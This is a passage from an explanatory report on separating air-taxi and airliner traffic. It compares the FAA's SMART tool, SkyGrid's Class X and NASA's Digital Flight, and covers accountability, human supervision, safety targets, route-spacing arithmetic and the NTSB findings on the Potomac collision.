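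SMART belongs to ICAO's strategic layer, although some official descriptions make it sound like a separator. *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management* (Graham, 2026) reported the FAA's statement that SMART can "identify potential conflicts before they occur". In April, Travel Tomorrow quoted Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that a controller could change a flight path an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict. But an airliner at 450 knots covers 900 nautical miles in two hours. If the forecast of its average speed is wrong by 1%, it will be 9 nautical miles from where the software expected it, almost twice the radar minimum. A forecast of that quality can be used to thin out a crowded area, but somebody still has to keep the aircraft apart when they get there. The FAA says that the software cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft.

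SMART also does little for air taxis yet. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* lists advanced air mobility among the users competing for the same airspace, but the agency planned the first demonstration for 24,000 feet and above, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. Between 21 September and 10 November, SMART helped to reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day, saving each about ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These figures measure efficiency rather than safety.

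On 10 November the FAA announced that it would use SMART at all 22 of its centres for traffic between airports. This was day 50 of what members of Congress had understood to be a 90-day evaluation before any national deployment. In an October letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they had asked the agency to pause and questioned whether a controller could override a recommendation that the facility's managers had already accepted. They also warned of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on automated advice, particularly when overworked. Software that advised controllers on separation would raise the same problem, because controllers would formally decide but might in practice approve whatever it proposed. House Democrats were still seeking details of testing, training and oversight in late November, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan,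 2026).

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, distinguishes planning from separation. "Humans will separate airplanes," its president, Nick Daniels, said in April, according to AVweb. Daniels also said that the country had lacked a system to help manage the airspace before the day begins, which is roughly what SMART offers. By November the union was complaining that the FAA had not consulted it on SMART's design, testing or implementation. That complaint is about how the FAA introduced SMART, but having a computer separate aircraft would contradict Daniels's position that humans will do it.

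### Pilots by eye

Visual separation requires no ground system, and because each pilot watches for other aircraft, extra traffic doesn't overload a central controller. Regulators and the public have accepted its safety record, although Lacher and colleagues note that recent mid-air collisions have brought more scrutiny. They also point out that nobody has calculated the remaining collision risk under either visual or instrument rules. An automated system will probably have to meet a numerical standard that neither of the methods it replaces has been shown to meet.

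This approach depends on clear weather and a pilot on board, so it could serve a first network of piloted aircraft but not the dense, pilotless traffic that operators hope for later.

### A central computer in "Class X" airspace

SkyGrid's white paper *Automated Flight Rules*, written with Wisk, sets out the central option. Wisk is developing a pilotless air taxi. SkyGrid, a Boeing joint venture, has published plans for third-party traffic services, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

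Automated flight rules (AFR) would be a third set of flight rules, alongside visual and instrument rules, under which automation manages conflicts. In Classes B, C and D, an AFR flight would operate much like an instrument flight. A controller could tell it to keep its own distance from a particular aircraft, even if nobody on board could see that aircraft. In Classes E and G, it would operate like a visual flight, using sensors instead of human sight. Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Conduct of Flight under Automated Flight Rules* (2025) would extend the rules to everything from private aircraft to ocean crossings, and allow existing air traffic control organisations, private companies or a combination to run the ground services.

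SkyGrid and Wisk want a new class of airspace for dense air taxi traffic, which they call Class X. Regulators would create it from existing low-altitude airspace, around a network of fixed routes between airports and vertiports. Operators are responsible for separation in the FAA's corridors, but in Class X a ground-based computer system would handle most of it and send instructions by data link. Controllers would decide which parts of Class X were open and how much traffic each part could take, but would not separate the AFR aircraft inside. Other aircraft could cross by following set procedures.

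For each flight, the system first reserves take-off and landing slots, as in the Dallas simulation. When the aircraft is ready to leave, the system begins departure metering, choosing a take-off time based on traffic at the departure vertiport, along the route and at the destination. If flights from two vertiports would reach a merge point at the same time, it holds one of them on the ground. SkyGrid proposes departure metering as the main way to space flights shorter than 30 nautical miles.

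During flight, the system corrects small errors by changing the aircraft's speed. Operators state in advance what range of speeds the aircraft can fly. Changing speed gives little control on a short flight. Over a 16-nautical-mile cruise, slowing from 120 to 110 knots delays arrival by only 44 seconds. An aircraft that abandons its landing needs a bigger correction, so the system looks for a gap in the arrival sequence and sends the aircraft a route to that gap.

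Throughout the flight, the system compares the aircraft's position with its assigned route, height and schedule. On a route that requires navigation to within 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres), it might flag any aircraft farther than that to either side. It then sends the aircraft instructions for returning, warns controllers if traffic outside the corridor may be at risk, and directs endangered aircraft out of the way. Controllers use a similar procedure today when an aircraft strays while approaching one of two closely spaced parallel runways.

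SkyGrid's hopes for closely spaced routes depend largely on computers reacting faster than a controller and pilot talking by radio. Suppose an aircraft flying at 120 knots veers 30 degrees towards a parallel route half a nautical mile away. It moves sideways at one nautical mile a minute, so it crosses the 0.1-mile limit after six seconds and reaches the other route 24 seconds later. In those 24 seconds, the system has to detect the deviation, choose a manoeuvre and transmit it, and the threatened aircraft has to move. At this speed and angle, each second saved would let planners put the routes about 31 metres closer together with the same margin.

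An intruder, such as a private aircraft that enters Class X unexpectedly, is harder to handle because the system has no information about where the intruder is going. The system would move the air taxis at risk, using logic similar to that in DAA equipment. It would also try to keep them inside Class X, avoid putting them in the path of other aircraft, limit the disruption and return them to their routes. These aims can clash, since the safest turn may lead out of the airspace or towards another air taxi.

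The system needs ground radar or an equivalent to detect such intruders. Many aircraft broadcast their positions, but some don't, an attacker can fake the signal, and jamming can disrupt the satellite navigation it relies on. Collision avoidance would stay on board, independent of the ground system.

SkyGrid's best argument for a central system is that one decision-maker can reorganise a whole stream of traffic quickly and predictably. But nobody has yet shown that such a system would be safe enough. SkyGrid lists the work still to do: the surveillance requirements, the hazard assessment, possible routes to certification and the demonstration of safety and capacity.

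Space is another difficulty. US designers typically leave 1.5 nautical miles between a published route and the edge of a controller's sector. If Class X needed the same margin on each side, two routes half a nautical mile apart would require a strip 3.5 nautical miles wide, in cities where the FAA's analysts found no unused airspace. Better surveillance and faster responses might justify a smaller margin, but the strip must also leave room for aircraft to dodge.

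### Each operator's own automation

NASA's Digital Flight concept would instead make each operator responsible for separating its own aircraft, using approved software. The term "self-separation" is slightly misleading, because the software could run in a ground control station or a data centre rather than on board, as long as the operator is responsible for its use.

One of the four elements Lacher and colleagues describe is the conflict-management software, which has three levels of tactical ability. At the most basic level, it avoids other aircraft using only their positions and estimated velocities. At the next level, aircraft also share their intended flight paths. This prevents false alarms, such as when a turning aircraft briefly points at another but will roll out before it becomes a threat. At the highest level, two aircraft exchange messages to coordinate a manoeuvre and can use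 a minimum distance suited to that pair. Each level should allow closer spacing than the one below.

The software would also have strategic tasks. It would meet arrival times that an airport or traffic manager sets. Where no such manager exists, it would form queues, as pilots flying visually do at airfields without a control tower. It would also delay or reroute its own flights when an area became too crowded for safe self-separation.

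The second element, information services and connectivity, uses data from the FAA and private suppliers to maintain a digital picture of weather, airspace restrictions and other conditions. The third, shared traffic and intent awareness, covers where other aircraft are and, if they take part in the scheme, where they plan to go. The fourth is a set of cooperative practices that developers would write into every operator's software. The team proposed twelve, including updating shared intentions, acting early, following right-of-way rules and giving way to aircraft on visual or instrument flights.

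The argument that this scales is that every additional aircraft brings its own separation capability, so controllers don't get more work with each flight. Fifty aircraft form 1,225 pairs, far too many for one person to watch, but each operator's software has to check only 49 other aircraft for each of its own. This is a strong argument against voice control but a much weaker one against Class X, because a central computer could also check 1,225 pairs in a fraction of a second. Finding manoeuvres that work for all the aircraft when there is little free space is harder for computers, wherever the software runs.

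Digital Flight deals with overcrowding by having operators hold back their own flights. But an operator that delays a flight is the only one to lose by it, while its competitors share the extra room. If delays were voluntary, each company would have a reason to let others wait, so a busy city would probably need an enforceable limit. That would bring back some of the central control that the concept is meant to avoid.

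### Central control and self-separation compared

When two aircraft are on a collision course, on-board software has the fewest steps between detecting the conflict and manoeuvring. A ground system has to receive a surveillance report, calculate a response and send it by data link. A conventional airport radar turns about once every five seconds, during which two aircraft closing at 240 knots get a third of a nautical mile nearer. Class X would therefore need faster surveillance. A central system probably has the advantage when many aircraft need new positions at once, for example when one abandons its landing and has to rejoin a full stream. SkyGrid argues that separate systems would lose time coordinating the new order, but it offers no measurements of the delay.

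If the central system fails, all aircraft in Class X lose their separation service at once. SkyGrid says that several systems might share the work, which could reduce this risk if the systems were independent of one another. With self-separation, if one aircraft's software fails, its neighbours can still avoid it. But self-separating aircraft may also rely on the same satellite navigation, information suppliers and software. If most operators bought the same software package, a single programming error could affect both aircraft in a conflict.

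Self-separating aircraft can also make manoeuvres that cancel each other out. Two aircraft meeting head-on are safe if both turn right, but if one turns right and the other left, they move to the same side. Common right-of-way rules prevent this as long as both aircraft have the same information, which Lacher and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to achieve in a fast-changing distributed system. The problem may matter most at busy junctions. In Aloor and Balakrishnan's simulations, which had no central coordinator, aircraft needed the most interventions on a forked route.

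A central system can choose manoeuvres for both aircraft together, but its instructions may contradict those from the collision-avoidance equipment on board. Such a contradiction contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people. A controller told one crew to descend while its on-board system issued an instruction to climb, and the crew followed the controller. SkyGrid lists the compatibility of its ground system with on-board equipment as a subject for further work.

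Both designs depend on data links. An aircraft in Class X that loses its link can no longer receive instructions from the ground system, although that system can still track it by radar and move other aircraft away. A Digital Flight aircraft can fall back on the most basic level of self-separation, which needs only surveillance but requires more space between aircraft. If the link fails across a city while aircraft are flying at the closer spacing that direct coordination permits, many of them will suddenly be too close together for basic self-separation, so a safe spacing would have to allow for that failure.

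Digital Flight looks easier to fit into existing airspace. It requires no new airspace class, and Lacher and colleagues expect controllers' duties to remain much as they are for visual flights. That expectation is more convincing for a few aircraft than for many, because air taxis would still have to coordinate with controllers near airports and join the arrival flows there. They would also have to give way to every visual and instrument flight. In dense traffic, a single passing helicopter could force several air taxis to move, disrupting the aircraft behind them. Class X would reduce such encounters by organising the crossings, but it would take airspace from other users.

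The two proposals overlap. SkyGrid accepts that decentralised systems can handle planning before take-off, and its AFR aircraft would keep themselves clear of other traffic in Classes E and G. Digital Flight allows for central managers of scarce resources such as runways. The proposals disagree about who should separate aircraft in flight where traffic is dense. A reasonable first network could use central departure metering while pilots and controllers continued to separate the aircraft. SkyGrid proposes this as its near-term step, and it would be useful whichever proposal was right about separation in dense traffic.

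### Who answers when the software is wrong

Lacher and colleagues argue that regulators won't approve self-separation until they know whom to hold accountable. They use definitions from the standards body ASTM, in which responsibility is the obligation to carry out a task and authority is the power to make the decisions it involves. Accountability is the obligation to answer for what the responsible party did or failed to do. An organisation can give a machine responsibility and authority, but a person or organisation must remain accountable.

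Aircraft maintenance already works this way, with each party relying on the others' work instead of repeating it. A pilot must make sure that a licensed mechanic has signed for the work on the engine, but doesn't inspect the engine before each flight. The mechanic is responsible for the work, the airline for hiring and training qualified staff, and the regulator for the licensing process.

Under Digital Flight, the operator would answer to the regulator for keeping its aircraft apart. A company supplying traffic data would answer to the operator and, if the regulator licensed it, to the regulator as well. Software developers would answer to the regulator through certification. Operators would also have a duty to cooperate with each other, as pilots flying visually do now, and could report a competitor that broke the rules. The courts would still decide who is liable for compensation after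 a crash.

The scheme is hard to apply when approved software gives faulty guidance. When discussing what operators owe each other, Lacher and colleagues write that an operator has met its accountability as long as its aircraft follows the approved software's guidance. Elsewhere they hold the operator accountable for the outcome. If two aircraft follow faulty guidance and collide, their operators have met their accountability under the first statement but not the second. The regulator would then have to examine the developers and its own approval of the software. A measurable standard for conflict management, which the same team proposes in a companion paper, would at least establish what each operator had promised to achieve.

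SkyGrid has left the accountability arrangements for Class X to a future publication. Responsibility might be easier to trace in Class X, since one organisation could run the separator, as air traffic control organisations do now. With self-separation, investigators might have to reconstruct the decisions of two operators' systems, which might come from different developers and use different data. Lacher and colleagues think that society tolerates such uncertainty less when a machine makes the decision than when a person does. If so, records showing why each system acted will matter as much as the formal chain of accountability.

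### What is left for people to supervise

One response is to keep a person in charge of the automation, which can mean several things. With a human *in* the loop, the system can't perform its function unless the person acts. Separation works like this today, because a pilot or controller makes every final decision. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can take over at any time, as a pilot does with an autopilot. A human *over* the loop can give guidance but can't take full control. For example, the remote pilot of a Global Hawk, a large military drone, can send it a new heading or waypoint but can't move its control surfaces directly. A human *out* of the loop can only start or stop the function, as with digital engine controls that have no manual override.

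Digital Flight aims for separation without pilots or controllers as a backup. SkyGrid would start Class X with light traffic and more human supervision, then move towards "little to no human supervision" as traffic grew. The 24-second example shows how little time a human on the loop would have to notice a problem, understand it, judge that the computer's answer was wrong and find a better one. In dense traffic, a supervisor with the right to take over might not be able to do so in time.

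*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, calls this an authority–responsibility mismatch, in which one party acts while another is responsible for the result. The responsible person has the extra task of monitoring the machine, and people are poor passive monitors. The paper adds that people are not bad at every kind of monitoring, and that poor design explains some of their failures.

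Neogi and colleagues also give the best reason to hesitate before removing people. They cite research on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of those events, and in over 45% of the malfunction cases the crew had no checklist or set procedure. The figures show that crews sometimes handle failures that designers didn't anticipate, but they cover only successful rescues, so they don't measure how often people make matters worse. Neogi and colleagues expect eVTOLs to keep relying on people to handle such failures for the foreseeable future.

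NASA and Wisk have begun to study how many aircraft one person can supervise. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a simulation they completed in July 2026, which connected Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to a nearby NASA control-tower simulator. One supervisor oversaw three simulated autonomous aircraft on fixed instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, among conventional traffic. The supervisor spoke directly to air traffic controllers in routine flight and when something went wrong.

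The researchers measured how quickly supervisors answered controllers, how long tasks waited, and how well supervisors understood the situation. They also measured workload with two standard scales, NASA's Task Load Index, which covers factors such as mental demand and time pressure, and the Bedford scale, which rates a person's spare capacity. The July account included no figures for any of these measures. Wisk and NASA said only that the results would support further work on communications, procedures and human oversight.

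The figures will apply to supervision rather than automated separation, because controllers handled the traffic under existing procedures. The most useful figure may be how long a pilot takes to answer controllers when two of the three aircraft need attention at once. If the delay is long, controllers will have to space those aircraft more widely, and one-to-three supervision will need fewer pilots but more airspace.

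Pilots' unions object to the direction of this work. The Air Line Pilots Association, which represents airline pilots in the United States and Canada, campaigns with its European and international counterparts to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck of every airliner. It argues that a second pilot shares the workload and catches mistakes in an emergency. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, but the incident figures that Neogi and colleagues cite support part of the argument. The campaign concerns airliners, but an air taxi with one pilot already falls short of its standard, and a supervisor on the ground watching three aircraft would fall much further short.

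## Setting a safety target and the minimum distances

Any system for keeping aircraft apart will sometimes fail, whether it relies on a controller, a central computer or each operator's own software. A regulator therefore has to decide how often it may fail. That limit also affects how close together aircraft may fly, because a wide gap gives a slow or imperfect system more time to correct a mistake.

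### The target level of safety

In aviation, a target level of safety is the highest accident rate, usually per flight hour, that a system may cause. ICAO's usual target for mid-air collisions en route is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours. It applies separately to collisions caused by errors to the side, in height and along the track. A planner who wants to move two parallel routes closer together has to show that the collision risk would stay within the target for sideways errors.

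European states also use a broader target, which covers accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes, including collisions on the runway. According to *Quantitative Safety Levels*, it is at most 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or about one in 65 million hours. Organisations disagree about where air traffic management ends, and air taxis would make that harder to settle. For example, if an operator's own software steers two aircraft into each other, it is unclear whether the accident counts against this target.

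Air taxis have no agreed collision target of their own. In its 2016 white paper, Uber Elevate aimed to make them twice as safe as driving, measured in deaths per passenger-mile. US roads have roughly 0.6 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles. Half that rate, at 120 knots, is about 4 deaths from all causes per 10 million passenger-hours. This is about 80 times ICAO's allowance for one dimension of collision risk, so a network could meet Uber's goal with a collision rate that ICAO would reject for airliners.

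A safety target set per flight hour is also harder to meet on short flights. An air taxi on twelve-minute trips takes off, merges with other traffic and lands five times in each flight hour, while an airliner may do so once in several hours.

Aircraft equipment has separate limits. Regulators classify each possible failure by its effect, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. For large aeroplanes, the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) use these classes:

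| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---:|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin or more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

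The one-in-a-billion limit came from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in aircraft systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. EASA applies the same limit to eVTOLs that carry paying passengers or fly over cities.

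An air taxi can meet that limit and still hit another aircraft, because the limit covers faults in its own equipment. The designers of a separator would have to classify its failures too. An unnoticed wrong instruction that puts two aircraft on a collision course would be catastrophic. If the system detects its own fault and warns everyone in time to spread out, the failure might be only major, and the limits allow major failures 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. A separator that reliably detects its own faults may therefore be easier to build than one that almost never fails.

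### Risk ratios

For equipment that acts as a safety net, regulators usually set a relative target called a risk ratio:

risk ratio = collision risk with the system / collision risk without it.

A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes nine-tenths of the risk. Analysts run the same simulated encounters with and without the system. They usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, because these are more common than actual collisions. The count includes any that the system causes, for example when a pilot follows its instruction to climb towards an aircraft that would have passed safely above.

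ICAO's standard for airliners' collision-avoidance equipment sets a maximum ratio of 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such equipment, and 0.04 when both aircraft have it and both crews follow its instructions. ASTM's detect-and-avoid standard for smaller drones sets a maximum of 0.18 for intruders that broadcast their positions and 0.30 for those that don't.

A fixed risk ratio does not limit the number of collisions. If aircraft fly at random, doubling the traffic doubles each aircraft's encounters per hour. At the same risk ratio, the collision risk per flight hour also doubles, and with twice as many flight hours, the city has four times as many collisions.

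In *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025) leave open whether the safety target for automated separation should be absolute or a ratio that compares automation with today's pilots and controllers. The collision risk under today's pilots and controllers is unknown, so the ratio has no reliable baseline. An absolute target also suits a growing network better. Wing and colleagues would derive an allowed rate of separation losses from an allowed rate of near mid-air collisions. They write these rates as 10⁻ˣ and 10⁻ʸ per flight hour and leave regulators and industry to choose the exponents.

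### When two layers fail together

ICAO's three layers can make a very low accident rate look easy to reach. Take some purely illustrative numbers. Planning leaves 0.1 conflicts per flight hour, the tactical layer misses 1 conflict in 10,000, and collision avoidance misses 1 in 10 of those. All three layers then fail at a rate of

0.1 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000,000 per flight hour.

A fleet of 1,000 air taxis, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would have two such failures a year. Not all of these losses of separation would be collisions, but counting them all as collisions is the cautious choice until someone has measured how many are.

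ICAO's rule against taking credit for collision avoidance removes the last factor, which leaves 1 in 100,000. To reach 5 × 10⁻⁹, the tactical layer could miss only 1 conflict in 20 million. If better planning cut conflicts to 0.01 per flight hour, the tactical layer could miss 1 in 2 million.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that the tactical system and the collision-avoidance system both rely on satellite navigation, and that losing it defeats both of them in 1 conflict in 100,000. This adds

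0.1 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 1,000,000 per flight hour,

so the total risk doubles to 2 in a million. The shared fault is ten times rarer than an ordinary miss by the tactical layer, but no second layer catches it.

| Illustrative case | Separate failures per million flight hours | Shared faults per million flight hours | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As above | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tactical layer misses a tenth as many | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
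| Shared fault a tenth as common | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Both improvements | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Once the tactical layer is ten times better, perfecting it could remove only another 0.1. The designer would do better to look for what the two layers share, such as a position source, a clock, a data link or a piece of software.

A real loss of satellite navigation would probably be worse than this. Aircraft would drift from their planned paths and times, so the planning layer would leave more conflicts unresolved just as the other two layers stopped working. The loss could also affect every aircraft over a city at once, which an average rate per flight hour doesn't show. One defence is to give the last layer its own measurements. The collision-avoidance equipment on airliners sends a radio query to another aircraft's transponder and calculates the distance from the time the reply takes, so it doesn't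 need a satellite position.

### How far apart to put two routes

The target level of safety also governs the spacing between parallel routes. Suppose an aircraft flying at speed *v* turns off its route by an angle *θ* towards a neighbouring route. The system notices when the aircraft is a distance *a* from its own centreline, and then needs a time *t* to get the threatened aircraft out of the way. By then the stray aircraft has moved sideways by

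*d* = *a* + *v* *t* sin *θ*.

At the speed and angle of the Class X example, 120 knots and 30 degrees, an aircraft leaving its course drifts sideways about 101 feet a second. If the alert threshold is 0.1 nautical miles (608 feet) and the response time is 10 seconds, the drift uses up about 1,620 feet of separation before any margin. The response time runs until the threatened aircraft has banked and started moving away.

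The 30-degree turn is a conventional worst case. FAA analysts used it to study simultaneous approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, and they counted any miss of less than 500 feet as a failure. An air taxi route needs a similar miss distance, plus another 608 feet because the threatened aircraft can be that far off its own centreline and still be within its limit.

| Response time | Distance used before margins | Route spacing with both margins |
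|---|---:|---:|
| 20 seconds | 2,633 feet | 3,741 feet |
| 10 seconds | 1,620 feet | 2,728 feet |
| 5 seconds | 1,114 feet | 2,222 feet |
| 2 seconds | 810 feet | 1,918 feet |

If automation cut the response time from 20 seconds to 5, a strip 2 nautical miles wide could hold six parallel tracks instead of four. Cutting it from 5 seconds to 2 would reduce the spacing between tracks by only another 304 feet, and even an instant response would leave them 1,715 feet apart. To bring the tracks closer than that, designers would have to improve navigation.

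An alert threshold of 0.1 nautical miles is already tight. The matching navigation standard, RNP 0.1, requires an aircraft to stay within that distance of its path for at least 95% of the flight time. An aircraft that barely met this standard could be outside the threshold for three minutes in every hour. Operators would need to navigate more accurately than the standard requires, or the system would issue many false alarms. Wing and colleagues note that 0.1 is also the smallest value regulators have approved.

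Wing and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from mountain flying. On some instrument approaches, an aircraft may pass a canyon wall at a distance of twice its RNP value, with no further buffer. Applied to two air taxis with RNP 0.1, the rule would allow paths 1,215 feet apart. That distance covers ordinary navigation errors, but it is less than the 1,620 feet that a 30-degree turn uses in the 10-second example. The rule is also meant for an aircraft passing a fixed obstacle, whereas both air taxis can stray from their paths. Wing and colleagues accept that the idea needs extensive analysis.

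How often a 30-degree turn happens matters as much as its geometry. Suppose, again only for illustration, that it happens once in 100,000 flight hours, that a neighbour is in the way 1 time in 10, and that the system responds too late 1 time in 1,000. The collision rate is then 1 in a billion flight hours, within ICAO's sideways allowance. If the system responds too late 1 time in 100, the rate is 1 in 100 million, twice the allowance. Planners therefore need to know the response time that the system meets in 999 of 1,000 cases, rather than the average. Those cases must include ones when a message has to be sent twice or a radar sweep misses the aircraft.

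SkyGrid has not published a minimum spacing for its Class X routes. It leaves the figure to future collision-risk studies modelled on the earlier work on parallel approaches.

### The Potomac collision

Before the January 2025 collision at Washington's Reagan National Airport, helicopters and airliners shared the airspace over a stretch of the Potomac with far less room between them. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, gives the measurements.

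The jet was approaching runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. The new approach crossed the east bank of the Potomac, where helicopters followed a charted path called Route 4 at a maximum of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glidepath. Route 4 had no charted side boundaries, and the gap would be smaller if the helicopter flew farther out over the river or if the airliner was low.

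Ordinary errors could use up the 75 feet. Army standards let pilots stray up to 100 feet from their intended height, and altimeters could pass a maintenance check with errors of up to 70 feet. Together, these permitted errors could put the helicopter 95 feet too high to clear the jet. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Radar data from the 13 months up to the accident showed that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights along that part of the route had exceeded the height limit at some point.

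FAA staff testified that the agency had not designed helicopter routes to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart, but most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed believed that staying at or below the published height kept them separated from aeroplanes. In practice, safety depended on controllers choosing to hold helicopters back while aircraft landed on runway 33, and on pilots seeing each other.

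Both defences failed that night. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners and had a heavy workload. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that the crew had not positively identified it. When the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, a 0.8-second press of a microphone switch in the helicopter blocked the key words.

The jet's collision-avoidance equipment sounded a "Traffic, traffic" alert about 20 seconds before impact. It gave no instruction to climb or descend because those instructions are disabled below 900 feet during descent. Its designers set that cutoff to prevent false alarms, since early versions had reacted to aircraft waiting on the ground. The last factor of 1 in 10 in the layered calculation therefore did not apply.

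The causes the NTSB named included the FAA's placement of the helicopter route so close to an approach path, the FAA's failure to review the route or act on warnings, and an overreliance on visual separation. The NTSB also blamed the crew's ineffective visual separation, the tower team's degraded performance, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter error. FAA rules required an annual review of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce a record of one for the Washington chart.

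Before the collision, a 2013 near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area had led a group of tower controllers to propose moving Route 4 inland, over a motorway. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security, though investigators found no documents about the request. The group later asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the chart, including the one where the collision happened. The FAA declined because its charting rules reserved such marks for hazards on the ground.

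The radar data also show that between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The data don't show whether pilots had each other in sight, so many of the wider encounters may have been routine. But the 85 closest encounters, which averaged about two a month and all involved arriving aeroplanes, should have prompted a review of the route.

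Flights near the airport received 13.9 collision-avoidance instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, so the airport looked safer than average by this more familiar measure. But the measure excludes the low encounters beside the runway, because the equipment gives no instructions near the ground. The equipment still gives simpler traffic warnings at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them.

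Air taxis will have the same problem around vertiports, where they fly low and close together. SkyGrid expects them to use equipment such as ACAS Xr, a collision-avoidance system for helicopters whose standard is still in draft. Under the draft, the system would stop giving alerts at 100 or 200 feet, with the final figure undecided. For airliners, the NTSB simulated the accident with a newer system, ACAS Xa, modified to give instructions down to 300 feet, and the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. That result covers one encounter and assumes the crew would have responded, so the NTSB asked the FAA to study whether a lower cutoff is feasible before requiring one.

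The FAA removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport in March 2025. The NTSB has also asked the agency to make vertical separation from approach and departure paths a design requirement for every helicopter route, and to publish a database of close encounters using one objective definition. Corridor planners could adopt both from the start. A corridor under an approach path needs a vertical error budget as well as lateral spacing, and somebody has to keep checking the heights aircraft actually fly.

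### Required conflict management performance

Planners must also decide whether every aircraft needs the same minimum distance. Wing and colleagues propose that an operator with a better system should be allowed to fly closer to other traffic. Their scheme, required conflict management performance (RCMP), would set both the test an operator must pass before its software may separate aircraft and the minimum distance the operator may then use.

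An approval for "RCMP 1.0", for example, would allow a minimum lateral separation of 1 nautical mile. The number could be a time instead where that made more sense, and a regulation would set the vertical minimum. A less capable system could meet the same collision target with a larger minimum. A company flying a few cargo aircraft over open country might accept RCMP 3.0, while an air taxi company would have a reason to invest in a system approved for a smaller one.

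When two approved aircraft meet, both use the larger of their two RCMP numbers, so an RCMP 1.0 aircraft and an RCMP 2.0 aircraft stay 2 nautical miles apart. An approved aircraft would use a distance compatible with detect-and-avoid standards when it meets a visual flight, and the controller's minimum when it meets an instrument flight. Close spacing would therefore be available only where most of the traffic had approval, so the first operators would get little immediate benefit in mixed airspace.

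A later version would let aircraft that coordinate their manoeuvres directly use the *smaller* of their two approved distances. An aircraft approved for 0.1 nautical miles and one approved for 0.5 could then pass 0.1 nautical miles apart. Wing and colleagues assume that the second aircraft's 0.5 limit isn't due to poor position data. A regulator would have to check this for each pair, since exchanging messages can't correct a wrong position.

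The approval number combines the performance of the separation software and the systems it depends on. Navigation, surveillance, communication and the control links from ground software to aircraft already have performance measures that could be adapted. Information services and the separation software have no such measures. For the software, Wing and colleagues suggest measuring how often it misses a conflict, reports a false one, finds a solution in time, and warns promptly when it can't.

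If one of the systems deteriorates in flight, the aircraft could switch to a larger minimum distance. This works for a slow data link, but not when a sensor's range is too short to maintain the larger distance. Some sensors for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their positions have such short ranges that even preventing collisions is difficult, and haze, rain or ground clutter can shorten the range further.

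Regulators already tie some separation distances to aircraft equipment. Since November 2016, ICAO's *Performance-based separation* standards have reserved certain minima for pairs of aircraft that meet set levels of communication and surveillance performance. Those rules apply where controllers separate aircraft without radar, mainly over oceans. They allow position reports to take minutes to arrive, whereas air taxis would need responses in seconds.

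RCMP mainly lacks a calculation connecting performance, distance and collision risk, which Wing and colleagues describe only in words. They suggest that, as in the navigation standards, an aircraft should achieve its RCMP number 95% of the time, probably counted by encounters because most flight time involves no other aircraft nearby. That requirement alone would permit a breach in 1 encounter in 20, while the tactical layer in the illustrative calculation misses 1 conflict in 10,000. RNP also requires an alert when the chance of being more than twice the permitted distance off the path exceeds 1 in 100,000. RCMP would need a similar limit on large errors, because those cause collisions.

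Wing and colleagues would start with large minimum distances in quiet airspace, such as above 60,000 feet or in remote regions, and reduce them as operators gather evidence. Early flights over cities could carry a safety pilot. Starting with large distances is sensible, but flights that stay miles apart seldom test whether a system can respond in five seconds. To learn whether a smaller minimum would be safe, operators would have to record position errors and response times in every encounter, however distant, because counting collisions would take far too many flight hours.

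## Separation by schedule, by rule and by optimised table

Anyone who proposes a learned policy for separation has to show that it beats the methods that need no learning, or that it handles something they can't. Engineers can already compare flight plans before take-off, project aircraft paths forward with geometry, and compute in advance the best response to each of millions of possible encounters. Delivery drones in Texas rely on flight-plan comparison every day.

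### Flight plans as blocks of space and time

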